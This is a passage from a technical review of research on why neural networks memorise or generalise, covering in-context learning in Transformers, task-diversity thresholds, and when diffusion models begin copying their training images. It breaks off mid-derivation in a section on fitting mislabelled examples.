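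*In-context learning* means learning a task from the prompt without changing the model's parameters. For instance, a language model that reads a list of invented verbs with their past forms can usually supply the past form of the next one. Researchers study this ability with small artificial tasks because they can write down the best possible predictions for those tasks and check which ones a network matches.

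### Drawing balls from an urn

The simplest such task comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Before training, the researchers create $D$ urns, choosing each urn's mix of $m$ types of ball at random, with every mix equally likely. The number $D$ is the *task diversity*. For each training sequence, a program picks one urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back, and the network predicts each next ball. The sequences are always new, but they all come from the same $D$ urns.

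The *memorising predictor* $M$ knows the $D$ urns and assumes that the balls came from one of them. Let $w_{d,k}$ be the share of type $k$ in urn $d$, and let $c_j$ be the number of balls of type $j$ seen so far. Then

$$M(k) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\, w_{d,k} \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_d \propto \prod_{j=1}^{m} w_{d,j}^{\,c_j}$$

where $p_d$ is the probability that urn $d$ produced the balls. The *generalising predictor* $G$ ignores the training urns and assumes that any mix is possible. After $c$ balls in total, it predicts

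$$G(k) = \frac{c_k + 1}{c + m}$$

Suppose the balls come in two colours and there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 30%. The table gives each predictor's probability that the next ball is red.

| Urn in use | Balls seen | True share of red | $M$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training urn | 4 red, 1 blue | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| First training urn | 80 red, 20 blue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
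| New urn | 10 red, 10 blue | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| New urn | 50 red, 50 blue | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

On a training urn, $M$ is better mainly while the prompt is short. On a new urn, $M$ assigns more and more probability to the closest training urn as the prompt grows, even though that urn is the wrong one.

"Memorising" here means storing tasks rather than sequences. $M$ predicts new sequences from the training urns very well, so an ordinary test set would not reveal memorisation. Researchers have to test the network on new urns to detect it.

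$M$ always has a lower expected training loss than $G$, because every training sequence comes from one of the $D$ urns. $M$ only has to identify the urn, which adds at most $\log_2 D$ bits to its loss per sequence, or 2 bits for 4 urns and 9 bits for 512. $G$ has to estimate the whole mix, which adds about 13 bits on average for 128 balls of 8 types. The advantage of $M$ therefore shrinks as the number of urns grows, but it never disappears. If networks always found the lowest training loss, they would never learn $G$.

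### A threshold and a disappearance

They do learn it, and the number of tasks matters a lot. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers on prompts with up to 16 examples. Each example had an input of eight numbers and an output equal to a weighted sum of them plus noise. The hidden weights were the task. Here $G$ is *ridge regression*, which fits the weights to the prompt with an L2 penalty on their size. $M$ is an average of the training tasks' weights, in which tasks that fit the prompt better count for more.

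With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like $M$ and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards $G$. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed at a *task-diversity threshold* between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, more sequences moved the network towards $M$, while above it they moved the network towards $G$, even though $M$ would still have had a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and enlarging a small network raised it.

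The second finding is that the general method may not last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave networks eight labelled drawings of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the prompt. It could also recall the label from memory, because each character kept its label throughout training. To distinguish copying from recall, the researchers tested the networks on prompts with the characters randomly relabelled 0 or 1, so only copying worked.

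Accuracy on these prompts rose far above chance and then faded over tens of millions of training steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same set-up had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. This *transience* is surprising because copying already gave the right answer to every training prompt. Using more characters slowed the decline, but making the network deeper had no consistent effect. L2 regularisation seemed to prevent the decline, at least up to a point.

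### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both findings with one formula. They treat training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, and they make two assumptions about networks.

The first is a bias towards simplicity. Before training, a predictor $Q$ has a probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity and the exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between a short program and something a Transformer can easily compute. The second is that the loss falls as a power of the number of training steps $N$:

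$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of every sequence. A network whose loss follows this curve learns less from each successive step, so $N$ steps are equivalent to only about $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ steps of ideal learning, where $\gamma$ is a constant.

Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of $M$ against $G$:

$$\eta = \gamma\,\Delta L(D)\,N^{1-\alpha} - \ln 2\,\left(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G^\beta\right)$$

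The *loss term* is the part with $\Delta L$, the average training loss of $G$ minus that of $M$. The *complexity term* is the part subtracted from it. According to the formula, the network's output is a mixture of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on $M$ and the rest on $G$.

Early in training the loss term is small, so $G$ dominates because $M$ has a longer description, which includes a table of all the urns. The loss term keeps growing and the complexity term doesn't, so $M$ eventually dominates. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the loss gap is 0.02 and the complexity term is 4.

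| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity term | Share of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| 160,000 | 8 | 4 | 98% |

The two terms are equal at the crossover time

$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G^\beta\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More urns make the table longer, which raises the top of the fraction, and shrink the advantage of $M$, which lowers the bottom. The exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies both changes. If doubling the number of urns multiplies the complexity term by 1.6 and cuts the loss gap by a tenth, the crossover in the example moves from 40,000 steps to about 126,000. With enough urns, no practical training run reaches the crossover. On this account, a task-diversity threshold is the number of urns above which training ends before memorisation takes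 over.

The formula also helps to explain why models memorise first and generalise later in grokking. In modular addition, the memorised answers and the rule both fit the training data, so memorising has almost no advantage in loss to offset its extra complexity. The size of the loss gap may also explain why weight decay moved the threshold for Raventós and colleagues but seemed not to affect the critical dataset size in grokking. A stronger penalty can outweigh the better fit of $M$, whereas the two solutions in grokking fit about equally well.

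### How well the formula matches real training

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small Transformers on the urns, on linear regression and on a classification task in which the network can copy a label from the prompt or recall it. They varied the size of the tasks, the length of the prompts and the width of the networks. For each combination, they mapped behaviour over 11 levels of task diversity, from 4 to 4,096, and 100,000 training steps. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each of 72 maps, using 80% of the points and keeping the rest to check the fit.

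The formula's predictions closely matched the networks' outputs. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 in linear regression (1 would be perfect), the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 in classification. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, the formula predicted that memorisation would happen much too fast.

An $R^2$ of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it seems, because $M$ and $G$ often give nearly the same answer, as they do after 100 balls from a training urn. A stricter check is to measure where the network lies between the two predictors, from 0 (identical to $G$) to 1 (identical to $M$). The share the formula gives to $M$ correlated with this position at 0.98 or higher in all three settings, even though the researchers had not fitted the formula to those measurements. This is strong evidence for the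 general shape of the trade-off.

The evidence for the complexity term is weaker. To estimate $K$, the researchers wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any table it needed, compressed the result with four programs, and took the smallest file size. This estimate tracks the growth of the table well, but it is a poor measure of how hard it is for a Transformer to copy a label compared with recalling one. In three classification conditions, the networks memorised small task sets more readily than the file sizes implied, and the researchers multiplied the size of $G$'s code by five to restore the fit.

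They also found that wider networks memorise more. As they widened the layers that process each position, the fitted $\beta$ fell roughly exponentially, which they interpret as larger models penalising complexity less. But wide networks may instead memorise faster. Song and Ye found in modular arithmetic that increasing model size sped up memorisation much more than rule-learning, and either a weaker preference for simplicity or a difference in speed could explain the lower fitted exponent.

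Testing the predicted crossover times required much longer runs of 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. As predicted, the crossover time grew more than proportionally with diversity, but at the two highest levels of diversity the networks memorised even more slowly than the formula predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between $G$ and $M$, which is impossible under the formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, it worked when the learning rate first rose to its full value over 500 steps, but failed when that rise took 5,000 steps.

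Other data make the growth rate less certain. Raventós and colleagues recorded the step at which a small network came closest to ridge regression before turning away. Up to about 1,000 tasks, this step grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of tasks multiplied it by only about 1.4. With more tasks, the networks kept approaching ridge regression throughout 2 million steps. Both results can hold, because $N^*$ describes the halfway point rather than the moment of closest approach, but the evidence for faster-than-proportional growth comes mainly from the urns.

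The two groups also disagree about what happens above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with high task diversity kept moving towards $M$ relative to $G$, and they present this as refuting the claim that more training only brings such networks closer to $G$. Their networks were getting closer to both predictors, but approaching $M$ faster, so the two descriptions can both be true of the same run. Their runs were too short to show whether such a network would eventually memorise.

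### Complexity as a count of effective parameters

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar trade-off from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Suppose a solution $u$ has a loss of $\ell(u)$ on $n$ samples. Bayesian inference prefers the solution with the smallest value of

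$$n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\ln n$$

The *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from the solution. The volume of nearby parameter settings with a loss within $1/n$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that volume gives the second term. When a solution has a small $\lambda$, many changes to its parameters barely raise the loss, so it behaves as if it had few parameters.

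If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but has a $\lambda$ that is 20 higher, it becomes the better choice when $0.01n$ exceeds $20 \ln n$, at about 19,800 samples. With half the loss advantage, it takes about 42,600 samples. Unlike the complexity term in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, $\lambda \ln n$ keeps growing with $n$, but it grows slowly enough that the loss advantage eventually outweighs it.

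Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on linear regression and estimated $\lambda$ by adding noise to the finished networks. With very few tasks, memorising had lower loss and lower complexity than ridge regression, and the networks memorised without approaching it first. As the number of tasks rose, the memorising networks became more complex, overtaking ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transience began. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, while with 362 or more they stayed close to it.

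These measurements support the trade-off without relying on file sizes, but only qualitatively. The estimated complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, although the theory predicts that it should keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks had memorised the tasks only approximately. The theory also describes Bayesian inference on a growing number of samples, so applying it to steps of gradient descent is an analogy. The theory predicts that memorising is always favoured eventually, and Carroll and colleagues leave open why their networks with many tasks showed no sign of this.

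Their threshold is also about a hundred times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found for regression problems of the same size. The networks, the noise and the definition of the threshold all differed. A task-diversity threshold therefore depends on more than the task.

### What the next-token loss already charges for

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* gives a different reason to expect general solutions. As a network reads a prompt, its internal signals hold a provisional model of the task, and its parameters act as the learning algorithm that updates this model with each example. The total loss over the prompt equals the length of a prequential code, so a low loss requires learning each task from few examples, which favours simple models of the task.

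This explains why training on next-token prediction produces fast learners, but not why they would learn $G$ rather than $M$. On the training urns, $M$ has the shorter code. The loss includes the complexity of the model that the network builds from the prompt, but not the complexity of a table of urns stored in the parameters. The paper relies on a large variety of tasks to keep the learning algorithm itself simple, but in its experiments trained networks could still fail on new kinds of task. Something outside the loss, such as the simplicity bias that Wurgaft and colleagues assume, has to penalise the table's complexity.

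### Speed, capacity and the shape of the tasks

Several studies from 2026 suggest that loss and complexity are not the only factors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from $K$ random *Markov chains* with ten states each. A Markov chain is a table that gives the probability of each next state from the current state. A network can generalise by counting how often each state appears. It can predict better by counting which states have followed the current one. It can also use either kind of count to recognise a memorised chain. This gives four predictors, compared with the two that Wurgaft and colleagues had.

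All the networks began by counting single states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then switched to memorising and never learned the better general method, while those trained on more learned it suddenly. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains from different random starts, some learned the general method quickly and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

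Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between mechanisms. Whichever predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and therefore larger updates, while the other falls behind. When they slowed only the general method's learning, by scaling down some of its gradients, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave a later layer the identity of the chain in use, the threshold rose tenfold. The second change also makes memorising simpler, so its effect could come from speed or complexity. The first changed neither the data nor what the network could compute, and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could reproduce its effect only with different fitted values.

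Networks trained on more than 94 chains learned a general method first but still memorised the chains later. The delay was roughly proportional to $1/(K_2 - K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ is near 7,000. Going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 halves the distance to $K_2$, which quadruples the delay. Gibson and colleagues propose that beyond 7,000 chains the network lacks the capacity to store and recognise them, so it keeps the general method indefinitely. This limit is an extrapolation, since no experiment can run forever, but a separate estimate from the share of chains the networks had memorised agrees with it. If it is right, it would answer Carroll and colleagues' open question for this task.

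Memorising also takes time because a network has to work out what the training tasks are, whereas $M$ has an exact table of them from the start. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calculates this cost for documents generated from $D$ topics, each with its own probabilities for $K$ words. After $N$ documents of $T$ words, the specialised solution's loss is still above its eventual minimum by about

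$$\frac{DK}{2NT}$$

With 100 topics and 1,000 words, the specialised solution requires estimating 100,000 probabilities, so after 10 million words of training its loss is 0.005 per word above the minimum. If the general solution's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, the specialised solution overtakes it at 5 million words. With twice as many topics, overtaking takes twice as much text, or more if the general solution's disadvantage also shrinks. Above a threshold number of topics, the model learns the general solution first and keeps it for longer the more topics there are. This result does not require a preference for short programs.

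*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives equations for the whole course of training, which show a similar dependence on task diversity. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rises as training proceeds, but with 100 it falls steadily.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) questions whether there are two competing solutions. It studies *kernel machines*, which make predictions by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. Training only sets how much each stored prompt counts, so no new circuits can form. Kernel machines still learned to do linear regression from the prompt. They generalised first, and the theory predicts that they memorise later.

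In their account, the machine learns the memorising solution, $M$, term by term, simplest first. It starts with the average training task. Next it learns three-factor terms, which multiply an earlier output by its input and by the new input, and these are enough to come close to ridge regression. Terms with more factors then pull each prediction towards the nearest training task. The general solution is $M$ before its complicated terms have been learned, so a model that generalises is underfitting. The experiments matched the theory closely but only went up to 50,000 training prompts, while the theory's full curve extends to $10^{12}$.

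Ridge regression needs only the average and spread of the tasks, while the later terms depend on finer details of how the tasks are distributed, so a network should be slower to memorise tasks that lack those details. Turnbull and Simon removed some of the details from a set of training tasks without changing the number of tasks, and Transformers took substantially longer to memorise them. A table of the altered tasks would take up about as much space as a table of the originals, so storage size can't explain the delay. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a bell-curve distribution, and that the number of tasks matters because a larger random sample usually resembles one more closely.

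## Why do image generators make new images when copying would score best?

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. A model with the lowest possible training loss could only reproduce its training pictures, but diffusion models mostly make new ones. The best-supported explanation is that they generalise first and memorise much later, and that training usually stops after they generalise but before they memorise. Transformers that learn from their prompt can also learn in this order.

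### Learning to remove noise

During training, a program takes a picture $x_i$, which is a list of pixel values, and adds random noise to every pixel. The network receives the noisy picture and has to guess the clean one. If $Z$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\sigma$ is the noise level, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m_\theta(x_i + \sigma Z,\ \sigma) - x_i \rVert^2$$

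where $m_\theta$ is the network's guess and the average runs over the training pictures, the random noise and a range of noise levels.

To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level $\sigma$ in small steps. Each time $\sigma$ falls by 1%, it moves the picture 1% of the way towards the network's current guess. Papers often describe the same process with the *score function*, $s(x) = (m(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, an arrow from the noisy picture towards the guess. If the guess is the best possible one, the arrow points in the direction that increases the probability of the noisy picture fastest.

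For a squared error, the best guess is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, with likelier pictures counting for more. During training, only the $n$ training pictures could have produced it, so the exact minimum of the loss is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

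The score that goes with this guess is the *empirical score*.

### Two training points on a line

Suppose a picture has one pixel and the training set has two pictures, −1 and +1. The formula then simplifies to $m(x) = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, a curve that rises from −1 to +1 and gets steeper as the noise falls. Suppose also that the two pictures came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess for new pictures from that bell curve is $x/(1+\sigma^2)$. The table compares the two guesses when the noisy value $x$ is 0.3.

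| Noise level $\sigma$ | Exact minimum of the training loss | Best guess for new data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

At high noise the guesses agree, because they depend almost entirely on the mean and spread of the data, which are similar in any reasonably large sample. At low noise the guess that exactly minimises the training loss jumps from −1 to +1 within a narrow interval around zero, and the position of the jump depends on which two points are in the training set.

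If the program starts from $x = 3$ at $\sigma = 10$, the second formula leads to 0.30, which is a new value. The exact minimum leads to +1 from every positive start, including this one, and to −1 from every negative start. The exact minimum still has the lower training loss. At $\sigma = 0.2$, its loss is almost zero, compared with 0.038 for the formula that is correct for the source.

In the random-label experiment, networks that fitted every true label still did well on new pictures. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't both fit its training data perfectly and generalise, because at the exact minimum of its training loss it generates copies of its training images.

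### Which noise levels lead to copies

In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and another on 50,000. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They then made pictures with one network but switched to the other for part of the noise range, which ran from 80 down to 0.002.

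| Noise levels handled by the other network | Copies, 1,000-picture network | Copies, 50,000-picture network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| High (above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Middle (0.14 to 8.4) | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Low (below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Only the middle range of noise levels mattered. At high noise, even the exact minimum is smooth and close to a linear function. At low noise, the exact minimum turns nearly every noisy test picture into a training picture, but surprisingly, the trained network almost never did. Dodson and colleagues explain this by where the training inputs lie. Nearly all noisy versions of a picture with many pixels lie in a thin shell around it. At low noise these shells are small, and noisy versions of pictures outside the training set fall outside them, where the loss hardly constrains the network. In part of the middle range, the shells cover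 most noisy pictures and the target is already specific to single training pictures.

Leaving those noise levels out of training should therefore reduce copying. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, skipping levels 1 to 5 cut copies from 78.8% to 0.7%. Image quality also improved, with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) falling from 3.72 to 2.35. FID measures how much the features of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. On 1,024 celebrity faces, skipping a wide range of levels cut copies from 75% to 9%, and skipping a narrower range cut them to 43%. With the faces, reducing copying lowered image quality. These small datasets were chosen because networks copy them easily, so the method still needs testing at the scale of a commercial generator.

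Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* that a low training loss need not lead to copying. They added noise to ImageNet training pictures and had a large generator remove it. The generator returned the original pictures even when they were up to about four fifths of the way to pure noise. This is partly ordinary denoising, since a good general model also recovers most of a slightly noisy picture. But larger generators also matched the empirical score, the denoising rule that would reproduce the training pictures, more closely inside the thin shells where noisy training pictures lie. Outside the shells they matched it less closely, and generation leaves the shells after a few steps.

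Song and colleagues tested whether this gap matters. They kept the empirical score of a small set of pictures as the target, but trained networks to match it around many other pictures too. Networks that would otherwise have made new pictures made copies. So the loss favours copying most strongly on inputs the generator rarely encounters, and what the network does on other inputs depends on its inductive bias.

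### How long a network can train before it copies

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying starts. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 greyscale images of celebrity faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. The main network had 4 million parameters, and each step of stochastic gradient descent used up to 512 faces. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces and calculated the FID and the share that were copies by the same one-third rule.

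Image quality, as measured by FID, was best after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the dataset. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training picture. With 1,000 pictures, the model therefore produced good new faces without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 pictures, this period lasted until about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying starts before the faces are good.

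A network trained on 1,024 faces went through both stages. It made no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its faces were copies after 1.62 million steps. Ending training inside the window is a form of *early stopping*, which acts as regularisation even though the objective doesn't penalise complexity.

Making the network wider sped up both stages by the same factor. The table applies the scaling rules that Bonnaire and colleagues found for three widths.

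| Width | Parameters | Good faces after | Copies with 1,000 faces after | Copies with 10,000 faces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 steps | 600,000 steps | 6 million steps |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 3 million steps |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 1.5 million steps |

The window therefore opens at about the same number of pictures for all three widths. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, increasing the network's size sped up memorisation much more than it sped up learning the rule. Three widths are too few to show whether the pattern holds for much larger generators.

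Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the number of training steps before copying starts is proportional to the size of the dataset. The result held for networks of half a billion parameters trained on CIFAR-10, for a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on a small set of pictures, and for diffusion models that generate text. The number of steps per picture varies, however. One of their networks, trained on 16,384 pictures, had already started to copy by step 262,144, which is only 16 steps per picture.

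### Why more data delays copying

The number of times a network sees each picture does not determine when it starts copying. Copying starts after 300 steps per training picture. With 512 pictures per step, the network has by then seen each picture about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. To test whether this repetition causes the copying, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every step, for datasets of 128 to 512 faces. After any given number of steps, every network had then seen each of its faces equally often. If repetition determined the timing, copying would have started at the same step in all of them, but the onset was still proportional to the size of the dataset.

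The linear model with 100 examples suggests a better explanation. In that model, each example's own weight learned 100 times more slowly than the shared weight. With 1,000 examples, it would learn 1,000 times more slowly than the shared weight, so storing an example would take ten times as long, while learning the shared pattern would take no longer.

Bonnaire and colleagues derive this for a two-layer network with $p$ random, fixed units in its first layer. The data are $n$ points from a bell curve in $d$ dimensions. Only the output weights change during training, so the equations are linear and the error splits into separate directions. The error in direction $k$ shrinks as $e^{-r_k \tau}$, where $\tau$ is the training time, so fitting that direction takes a time of about $1/r_k$. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$, the directions fall into three groups:

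- About $d$ directions have a rate that doesn't depend on $n$. Fitting them lowers both the training loss and the test loss.
- About $n$ directions have a rate proportional to $d/n$. Fitting them lowers the training loss but raises the test loss.
- The other directions affect neither loss.

Favero and colleagues reach a similar result for a broad class of kernel machines. Fitting the part of the empirical score that points to a single training picture takes a time of at least about

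$$\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}$$

where $\nu$ is 1 for a common type of network and 2 for the random-features model. Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples the time. This is related to spectral bias, since the low-noise target changes abruptly between training pictures.

Experiments on the effect of batch size have given conflicting results. Favero and colleagues found that it hardly changed the step at which memorisation began. Marion and Wu, who used batches of 16 to 128 pictures from CIFAR-10, found that doubling the batch halved the number of steps before memorisation began. Their networks had therefore seen each picture about equally often by then, whatever the batch size, as the repetition account predicts. Marion and Wu used much smaller batches than Bonnaire and colleagues, and they used the Adam optimiser, so both results may be right under different conditions. Repetition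 can't be the whole explanation, but the full-batch runs don't rule out a role for it in ordinary training with small batches.

### What the network has learned by then

A network that makes no copies hasn't necessarily learned the right distribution, since a generator of pure noise makes no copies either. The most convincing evidence that networks learn something general before they memorise comes from Favero and colleagues, who trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Starting from the same random noise, the two networks made nearly identical faces until they began to memorise. After that, each network's output moved towards its own training set. What they learned before memorising must have come from patterns common to both sets.

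With too little data, a network may never learn the complete pattern. Favero and colleagues trained networks on strings from a small artificial grammar with nested rules. Learning the full grammar takes about 4,000 training strings. A network trained on 16,384 strings wrote new grammatical strings before it copied any, while one trained on 256 wrote grammatical strings only once it was copying them. Networks trained on intermediate amounts of data learned the local rules but not the ones that apply across a whole string.

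Quality can also get worse inside the window. In one of Marion and Wu's runs, with 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures, FID fell, rose and fell again while the training loss kept falling. They don't know why, and they didn't see this on ImageNet. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) predicts that a simplified model goes through a possibly related stage, where the training loss is close to zero but the generator produces neither copies nor good new samples.

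FID is also poor at detecting copying. In Marion and Wu's runs, FID was almost the same whether they compared the output with training pictures or test pictures, even after the network had begun to copy. The gap between training and test loss was a better sign of copying.

The networks start to copy some pictures earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that networks trained on an artificial grammar copied typical strings before unusual ones, although each string appeared only once in the data. A training string counted as copied the first time it appeared in the output. A perfect generator would also produce typical strings more often by chance, so some of these early copies may not come from memorisation.

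### Rival explanations

Early stopping is one of several explanations for the lack of copies. They differ most clearly in what they predict if training never ends.

| Explanation | Prediction for unlimited training | What would bring copying back |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The network copies | More training steps |
| Limited model size | No copying if the dataset is too large for the network | A larger network |
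| Architecture | No copying if the network's structure prevents it | A different structure |
| Large learning rate | No copying | Smaller steps |
| Optimisation threshold | No copying above a certain amount of data | Less data |

The case for limited model size is strongest in small, controlled settings. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used data from a mixture of bell curves and models that could store $M$ centres. They compared the training loss of a model that knows the true mixture with that of a model that stores $M$ of the $N$ training points. The second becomes lower at about

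$$\frac{M}{N} = 1 - \frac{1}{C}\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{1+\psi s^2}\right)}$$

where $s$ is the width of each bell curve, $\psi$ is the ratio of signal to noise, $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2, and the bar means an average weighted by how much each noise level counts in the loss. If the average is 0.2 and $C$ is 1, memorising wins once the model can store 80% of the data. Giving more weight to high noise raises the average, so memorising wins in smaller models. At low noise the input nearly reveals the right answer, and a model that returns the wrong stored point makes a large error.

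Trained models did switch to copying at about 80%, and predictions for held-out settings were very accurate. But Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights in the average to match the observed switches. The theory therefore predicts that the threshold is proportional to $N$, but the 80% figure comes from the fit.

Limited size can't explain why networks large enough to copy their training pictures also make new ones for a long time during training. In Marion and Wu's experiments, enlarging either the dataset or the network improved the best image quality, but more data delayed copying while a larger network made it start earlier. A simple ratio of capacity to data would not explain this combination. Size may still matter for large datasets. In the longest run by Bonnaire and colleagues, with 32,768 faces, copying should have begun at 9.8 million steps under the rule of 300 steps per picture,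 but the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million.

Architecture probably affects what the new pictures look like more than whether a network eventually copies. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli have argued that convolutional networks make new pictures because they process small patches and treat every position alike. But the convolutional networks in these experiments copied when trained for long enough. Song and colleagues found that networks with more convolution made better pictures than Transformers at the same training loss, but Transformers reached a lower loss with the same amount of computing.

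The learning-rate explanation depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the curvature is $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. When $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. The exact minimum of the diffusion loss is usually very sharp. In small experiments, *Taking a Big Step* (2025) finds that the learned score approaches the empirical score as the learning rate falls. Marion and Wu found that with a higher learning rate, copying began earlier, but by less than the larger steps would suggest, and the best image quality improved. This effect appeared during training, but the theory describes only where training ends.

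In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) give a reason why training might never reach the exact minimum, even when the network is large enough to express it. When the initial weights are small, the network's units first turn towards directions set by an average over the training data. With few examples, this average reflects the particular sample, but with many it is close to the average over the whole source, which favours only a few directions, all related to the rule. The units gather in those directions, and training then gets stuck at a simple solution that doesn't fit the individual examples.

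For data with $d$ input features, Boursier and Flammarion prove under restrictive assumptions that training stops reaching the exact minimum once the number of examples exceeds roughly $d^3 \log d$, whatever the width of the network. They call this amount of data the *optimisation threshold*. Beyond it, the network ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution, the best straight-line fit. With 10 features, $d^3 \log d$ is about 2,300, and doubling the features multiplies it by about 10. The proof covers a supervised task with a two-layer network, so its application to diffusion models is a conjecture. That conjecture would be hard to confirm by experiment, because a network that will never copy looks the same as one that would copy after another ten million steps.

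Marion and Wu think early stopping is enough to explain why large generators rarely copy. At 300 steps per picture, a generator trained on a billion pictures would start to copy after 300 billion steps, and even at 16 steps per picture it would start after 16 billion. These figures are extrapolated a long way from small networks, but they leave a wide margin for error.

Deployed generators have nevertheless copied some of their training pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies from 2023 that found this in Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, though those studies don't show how often current generators copy. The copying is also consistent with the early-stopping account, because large collections of web pictures contain duplicates. A picture that appears 1,000 times has 1,000 times the weight in the loss of one that appears once, so by the same reasoning a network should store it about 1,000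 times sooner.

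## Can one network learn a rule and also store the exceptions?

A classifier can fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still be right about most new inputs, whereas a diffusion model that fits its training pictures exactly can only copy them. The classifier can therefore learn a rule and also store exceptions, as English speakers do when they form *jumped* by rule and memorise *went*. Whether the exceptions damage the rule depends on how far the effect of each stored label spreads to other inputs.

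### Fitting wrong labels without spreading the damage

In the linear model with 100 examples, the prediction for example $i$ is $u + v_i$, where $u$ is a shared weight and $v_i$ belongs to that example alone. Suppose every target should be 1, but someone has recorded $k$ of them as −1 by mistake. Gradient descent from zero fits all 100 recorded targets and ends with

$$u = \frac{100 - 2k}{101}$$

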